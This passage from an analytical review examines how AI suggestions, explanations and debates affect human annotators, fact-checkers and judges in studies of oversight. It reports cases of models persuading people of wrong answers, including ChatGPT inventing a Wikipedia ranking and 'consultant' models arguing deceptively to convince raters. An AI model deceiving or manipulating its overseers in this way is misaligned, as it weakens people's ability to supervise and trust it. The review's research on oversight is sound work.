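An adopted suggestion can still be wrong. When a news report left out a detail such as the number of wounded, most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested recognised the gap about a quarter of the time or less, and otherwise supplied an answer. An annotator who accepts an invented casualty figure makes a commission error. Gu and colleagues don't report how often annotators did this.

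AI suggestions can sway experts on more interpretive tasks too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy experts assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. With GPT-4's suggestions, the experts worked more than twice as fast (225 words a minute instead of 96), but the share of GPT-4's topics that they also chose rose from 44% to 71%. These figures are rough because the study used only four experts and four interviews, but they suggest that knowing the subject doesn't prevent anchoring.

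Whether adopting a suggested label is an error depends partly on what the labels are for. An annotator who accepts a label that the text clearly contradicts is wrong, but when the text supports several readings, choosing the suggested one is reasonable and calling it automation bias would be unfair. Reasonable choices may still spoil the data. For example, a researcher who asks five people whether a joke is offensive wants five separate reactions, and the answers are less useful if all five people saw the model's label first.

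### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One possible remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgments to make people think. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI, which recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations.

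Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people identified the ingredient that needed replacing:

| Condition | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

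When the AI was wrong, designs that forced people to think more than tripled their rate of correct answers, though they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI's suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is rough, since small changes in the averages would move it a lot.

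The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained the most. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant.

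Answering before seeing an AI's suggestion gives people little protection against its influence if they are unsure of their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 people gave their own answer and then saw an AI's. When the two differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% if they had been most confident. Deferring when unsure is sensible, but it gives the AI the most influence on difficult items, where people are also least able to spot its mistakes.

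For annotation, deciding first also gives up the time savings, since people must label every item themselves.

### Changing how the advice looks

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether changing the advice could help people who had already answered. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and asked them to estimate the contents of two jars from pictures. Everyone answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again.

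One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Ratio |
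|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But highlighting and implied answers also seemed to make them less likely to follow correct advice, so much of the effect may have been a general reluctance to use the AI. On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. None of the changes significantly improved the ratio when people estimated the contents of jars.

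Some of the "over-reliance" in this experiment did not reduce accuracy, because Bo and colleagues counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. Only 36% of people's first answers to the LSAT questions were right. The researchers argue that people would learn more by sticking with their own reasoning, but a company collecting labels would get a wrong label either way.

The changes also had drawbacks. People who had to work out the implied answer themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice about jars, relative to the time they took on their first answer. All three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

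### Warnings about anchoring

In the vaccine study, telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found the suggestions, which they adopted at a high rate in every version.

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried a more explicit warning in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*. Six analysts assigned topics to school improvement plans. Their agreement with the AI was 55% when they worked alone, 73% when they saw its suggestions, and 71% when they were also told to be sceptical because the suggestions might anchor them.

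The analysts also worked faster when warned, at 90 words a minute compared with 71 when they saw suggestions without a warning. This could reflect practice rather than carelessness, because every analyst did the warned condition last. The order also weakens the test of the warning, and six people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, a warning that worked well should have changed agreement by more than two points.

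The LSAT disclaimer is the best evidence in favour of warnings, but that evidence comes from two questions, and the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) in a study that made many comparisons. Bo and colleagues also expect that people would learn to ignore a disclaimer they saw every day. The disclaimer appears beside both right and wrong advice, as did the "Verify" label in Skitka's flight simulator.

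Other designs change what people see instead of telling them to be careful. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, shows people two conflicting model outputs, so they can't simply accept a single suggestion. Researchers have also tried showing fact-checkers the evidence without a verdict.

Circular scoring has a simpler solution, because a developer doesn't need unaided labels for every item. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, argue that anyone using automated labels should validate them against human labels. If people label a random sample of 400 items without seeing suggestions, the developer can estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, how often the model agrees with them. Annotators can then use suggestions on the rest, where saving time matters most.

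## Fact-checkers given an AI assistant

An AI assistant can suggest a label to an annotator, or it could find the relevant evidence and leave the answer to the person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by varying how much of an AI fact-checker's work people could see.

Their experiments are part of Google DeepMind's research on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervision gets harder as a system's abilities increasingly exceed its supervisor's, so the company doesn't plan to rely on people alone to supervise sufficiently powerful systems. For this approach to work, AI assistants must not pass their own mistakes on to the people they help.

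The raters checked 1,918 sentences from responses that Google's chatbot Gemini wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. One sentence, for example, claimed that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The raters worked in hour-long sessions, judging one sentence at a time, and could search the web. Three specially trained raters had already checked every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

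### Giving people the sentences the AI was unsure about

Jain and colleagues trained a Gemini 1.5 Pro model as an automated rater. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining attempts called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

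The automated rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual crowdworkers 75.1%. A majority vote of around five crowdworkers was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%. If five people were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, so the crowdworkers must often have misjudged the same sentences.

But people did better where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority vote 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the crowdworkers' ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest:

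combined accuracy = AI's accuracy on all sentences + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)

With 280 of 1,918 sentences going to people, this gives 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 89.3%.

When people rate only the sentences the AI is uncertain about, nobody checks its confident mistakes. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, so combined accuracy would have been only 93.5% even if people had rated all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly.

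The method also requires an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy, as this one's did fairly well. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the measured gain is probably a little too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and ordinary raters may outperform a newer one on fewer sentences.

### Ten versions of the screen

The next experiments tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. One group of raters worked without help. Nine others saw different parts of the AI's output:

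- search results only
- search results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence
- the evidence and the AI's reasoning about each claim, with or without its confidence (two groups)
- the AI's verdict, with or without its confidence (two groups)
- the evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without the confidence (two groups)
- two opposed cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't

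All nine versions carried a warning that the information could be misleading. The table shows how often individual raters were right. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's averages and regression results.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71% | about 65% |
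| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and its reasoning improved the most when the AI was right and got much worse when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. These raters saw the same quotations as the evidence-only group, so seeing the evidence didn't protect them from a wrong verdict.

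Showing the AI's confidence didn't protect them either. It was never above 62% on these sentences, which should have been a reason for caution.

Evidence with search results was the only version that significantly raised accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of quotations. The two opposing cases, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor clearly hurt. They contained twice as much text as the next longest version, and raters may have ignored them.

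None of this saved time. Raters took longer with every version than without an assistant, and longest with search results alone.

Whether to hide the verdict depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the table, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict would do better than the evidence-only group once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But raters may not add much to an AI that accurate. If it were right 87.7% of the time, those raters would score about 81%, which is worse than accepting every verdict. These projections are rough because the rates come from unusually hard sentences.

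### Which differences are reliable

Jain and colleagues compared nine versions with the unassisted group, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.006. The over-reliance in the two fullest versions remains significant at that threshold (p < 0.001 for both), but the overall benefit of evidence does not (p = 0.023). Evidence also wasn't significantly better than most of the other versions.

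The evidence is even weaker that a verdict misled raters when it came with a confidence score but not when it came alone. On sentences the AI got wrong, the regression coefficient for verdict and confidence was −0.356, just large enough to be significant (p = 0.042). Jain and colleagues found no over-reliance with another version whose coefficient was −0.343. That difference is too small to justify considering only one of the two screens safe.

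The researchers also acknowledge a problem with how the study measured over-reliance. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether the information on the screen was sound. The evidence-only group never saw the verdict, and the AI may have reached a wrong verdict from good quotations. The 64.0% therefore doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence. It is also based on only about 111 sentences, too few to rule out a modest harm.

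A bonus for accuracy did not eliminate the over-reliance. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without an assistant, the bonus raised their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, so they had been holding back some effort. But raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did far worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

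Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, found that people solving mazes accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher. One possible reason for the difference is that anyone can check a maze answer by tracing the route, while a persuasive argument about a disputed fact may still convince a careful reader. The 80% target may also have seemed out of reach to raters who averaged less than 70% on the hardest sentences.

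### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues wanted to see how much evidence could add to the combined system, but they needed enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. They reran the evidence-only version and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% in the first, unassisted wave.

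These raters had more practice than those in the first wave, though, and there were more of them per sentence (6.4 instead of 5.3). A final wave made the comparison fairer by giving practised raters either no assistant or one of three versions:

| Who rated the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First wave, no assistant | 89.3% |
| Repeat wave, evidence | 91.3% |
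| Final wave, no assistant | 90.3% |
| Final wave, evidence | 90.5% |
| Final wave, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Final wave, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters gained almost nothing from the evidence. Without the assistant, they correctly judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% for unassisted raters in the earlier comparison. The fullest version of the assistant significantly lowered their accuracy, to 70.0%.

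So most of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from better raters and more votes. Calling these raters "practised" may not be quite accurate, because people chose whether to come back, and those who were good at the task may have been keener to do so. Whatever made them better, they had less to gain from help and more to lose from bad advice, like the most skilled mammogram readers in Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis.

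### Passages and explanations in newer tools

Two experiments from 2026 also compared evidence with explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI's explanation.

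The paper gives each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. Together, these determine how many wrong answers people accepted:

false positive rate = ½ × [1 + (share accepted − accuracy) / share of answers that are wrong]

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% |
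| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% |

The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, yet people who saw explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as the others. In signal detection terms, the groups had similar sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.8 to 2.0) but different criteria for accepting an answer. The explanations made people approve nearly everything, while the paragraphs made them slightly too strict, perhaps because they rejected answers they couldn't confirm.

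The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues instructed the explaining model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and report its verdict. Participants in that group couldn't open the article, so they had little evidence to weigh against a false explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence, so many of these mistakes wouldn't qualify.

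Explanations may do less damage when people can also easily see the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the AI's certainty and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

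People relied on 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% when they saw neither. The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance. But fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation (55% to 57%) than when they had none (83%).

The two studies made different comparisons, which could explain why this seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' result. Warren's control group saw the verdict, so the experiment tested the effect of adding an explanation, whereas Jain's unassisted raters saw no verdict. It is also easier to reject an AI's answer by doing more research than by committing to the opposite answer.

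Almost two-thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim, probably partly because the documents were in the same window. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

### When people and AI together beat both

People with an AI assistant can do better than people without one and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

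People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One cited experiment illustrates the pattern with two tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all of its answers.

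In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI. That would explain why it made sense for Jain and colleagues to send people only the sentences on which people outperformed the AI. Raters who judged the whole set with the AI's help did not outperform the AI.

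The meta-analysis also found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. This would be expected if they often have the same effect as in the fact-checking experiments, where they led people to follow the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update on generative AI by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to tell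 whether this helped.

In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. They could still cause over-reliance, because an explanation can raise average accuracy while making the AI's mistakes harder to reject. The studies also differed in many other ways, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis.

Explanations may be more useful to people who find out afterwards whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given participants such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of either one alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), but that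 estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those 10 papers could explain the difference. Giving raters feedback would require sentences with known answers, which developers could mix into the raters' ordinary work.

Another option is to keep people's judgments separate from the AI's and combine them afterwards. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems outperformed either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. A rater who never sees the AI's verdict can't over-rely on it, but has to work unaided.

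## One-sided explanations, two-sided explanations and debates

The raters in the fact-checking experiments could search the web, but a rater judging an answer to a hard physics problem may have little evidence besides the model's own explanation. An explanation that gives only reasons for the answer could persuade the rater to accept a mistake, while one that also gives reasons against the answer might reveal it.

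Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared the two in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They took problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges and recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but could rarely solve such problems. Each person judged whether the model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a base payment of $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

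There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- Some people saw only the answer.
- Some also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it had produced while working on the problem.
- Some saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display.
- Some saw a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct.
- Some saw a two-sided explanation, with one argument that the answer was correct and another that it wasn't.

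| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

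The last column, sensitivity, is calculated from the first two.

The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It states that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but in its own results false trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

This measure can also fall without anyone catching more errors. People who saw the trace accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer (54%), but they accepted more correct ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted.

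The false positive rate (wrong answers accepted) avoids this problem. Because half the answers were wrong, it also follows from the paper's accuracy figures:

wrong answers accepted = 1 − (2 × accuracy − correct answers accepted)

Another table in the paper has slightly different figures for accuracy and correct answers accepted. Using those figures, the share of wrong answers accepted works out to 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for the two-sided one. With either set of figures, only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by more than a percentage point or two.

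### How much could be chance

Each condition included only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. A rate near 50% from so few judgments could easily be off by 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates could easily be off by 14. The widest gap in acceptance of wrong answers was 11 points, between one-sided and two-sided explanations. The two-sided explanation's advantage over the answer alone was 7 points.

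Palod and colleagues also ran regressions that allow for differences between people and between problems. In these regressions, people accepted significantly more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and were significantly more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). But the regressions compared the two-sided condition with three or four others on each of four outcomes, and neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for even four comparisons. A simpler comparison in the appendix gives a range for the 11-point gap that includes zero.

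Everyone also saw four of the same problems among their eight, and two of those four had wrong answers. Half of the judgments of wrong answers therefore concern the same two mistakes, so an unusually good or bad explanation of either one could have shifted the results.

In the table, people who saw the trace were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw a two-sided explanation (d′ of 0.57 and 0.54). This doesn't support the contrast in the abstract, which calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that improved this ability. People who saw the trace were, however, readier to say "correct" (a criterion of −0.39, compared with −0.19), so the two-sided explanation would be better where accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

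People's opinions of the explanations were unreliable. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace. But a different model had written the one-sided explanation after the AI had answered.

One example in the paper suggests how a two-sided explanation might help someone who can't follow the mathematics. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer consisted mostly of mistakes somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, with none found in the answer itself. A careful reader could take the lack of a definite objection as a good sign, as long as the model doesn't invent one.

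### When the model argues convincingly for a false claim

Invented objections were a problem in an earlier experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of each person's claims were false. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

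| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were about as accurate overall with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But the explanation misled them on most of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because people who saw only the claim did better on those claims.

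Two-sided explanations removed the over-reliance but also most of the benefit. By these figures, they would produce more correct judgments than one-sided explanations only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time. Palod and colleagues set the error rate at 50%, which favoured two-sided explanations.

ChatGPT sometimes made up facts to support the side it had to argue. For example, when arguing for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it said that Wikipedia ranked him third, and some people believed it. It correctly put him fifth when arguing against the claim.

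At other times ChatGPT argued badly for the wrong side, which gave people a clue. In about 27% of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they said that both arguments ended up supporting the same answer. When people caught a wrong one-sided explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so its wrong arguments might be harder to detect.

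People who saw both the passages and the explanation spent as long as those who saw only the passages, yet did no better overall. With 16 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But showing people two opposed cases made no clear difference in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study either.

### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. The study gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from an AI called "Theta". Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

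| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no explanation or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The overall level of agreement is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but the comparisons between rows are still informative.

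In this experiment, explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But the source links were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources might have made wrong answers more convincing.

Most people never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more. Sources may also have helped people who never clicked, if some became suspicious when an answer came without any.

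People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the model answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions on which they occurred.

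### The first debate experiments

In a two-sided explanation, one model normally argues both cases without responding to its own arguments. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and try to refute each other, and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They reasoned that training models to win debates would encourage honesty if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

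The earliest tests with human judges used human-written arguments, because the aim was to find out whether the format worked. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about long stories. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story. They did best when they also saw short extracts the writers had chosen, and adding the arguments did not help further.

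The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so the team added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The judges were the better-performing half of a group of freelancers and had up to five minutes. They answered 72% of questions correctly with arguments and rebuttals and 75% with only the story and extracts, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers penalised wrong answers more heavily, judges declined to answer more often and the arguments made even less difference.

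### Judges who can't see the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, later got better results with similar questions by letting only the debaters read the story. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters and judges came from the same group of 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team.

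For comparison, some judges questioned a single "consultant", who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The researchers describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a model tries to convince a rater regardless of whether it is right.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of human debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no advantage, with 78% accuracy compared with 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

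By the following year, debate also worked better than consultancy when the debaters were AI models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

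The researchers also varied how persuasive the arguments were, using AI models as judges. When consultants became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate, because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained the most. Greater persuasiveness in debates improved the judges' accuracy because it helped the debater with the correct answer more. This suggests that selecting arguments for a judge's approval needn't mislead the judge if an equally skilled opponent can answer them.

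### Why hidden information matters

A judge who hasn't seen the story is close to guessing, so any genuine quotation can help. Some of the improvement from 60% to 88% therefore comes from seeing evidence rather than from hearing two sides argue. Neither Michael's nor Khan's main comparison included judges who saw the quotations without the arguments. In the first of Parrish's experiments, where judges had the extracts and could skim the story, the arguments didn't help.

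The comparison with consultancy is fairer, since a consultant could also quote the story. Debate's 10-point advantage in both studies suggests that having an opponent helps. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence.

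Lies are also unusually easy to expose when the debate is about a hidden text. If one debater says that a character died and the other produces a genuine quotation in which the character is still talking, the judge doesn't need to trust either of them. But a quotation wouldn't settle a dispute about chemistry that depends on a principle the judge doesn't understand.

Hiding the text imitates some rating work reasonably well, such as checking a summary of a thousand documents. It imitates less well the work in which a rater has all the evidence but lacks the knowledge to use it. The people in Palod and colleagues' experiment were in that position, and they did only somewhat better than guessing even though they could see the whole problem and trace.

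### Debates about the real world

More recent experiments have used questions about which judges already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about Covid-19, using judges with differing beliefs about the pandemic, and found that debate worked better.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people, none of which used hidden text. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

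Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the change with debate was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that debate worked better than consultancy. After the arguments, the two groups' accuracy differed by about 9 points, which could be chance with fewer than 100 people in each group.

The debate group's accuracy had also started unusually low, below the 50% expected from guessing. If many of its members were guessing, their accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% whatever they read. The group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

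Two other groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with AI models, and their results provide some support. Average accuracy across the three groups rose from about 48% to 58%, so a modest benefit from reading debates seems likely. The discussions added little or nothing, but combining several people's separate judgments, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy.

| Experiment | Who argued | What judges could see | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
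|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | Story (5 minutes) and extracts | 72% | – | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No source text | 58% | 49% | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy |

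The questions and judges differed too much between rows to measure the effect of hidden information precisely. Still, debate helped most when debaters could prove their claims about a text the judge couldn't read. Carro and colleagues cite two other findings that fit this. Without hidden information, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising the right answer.

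### When debate fails

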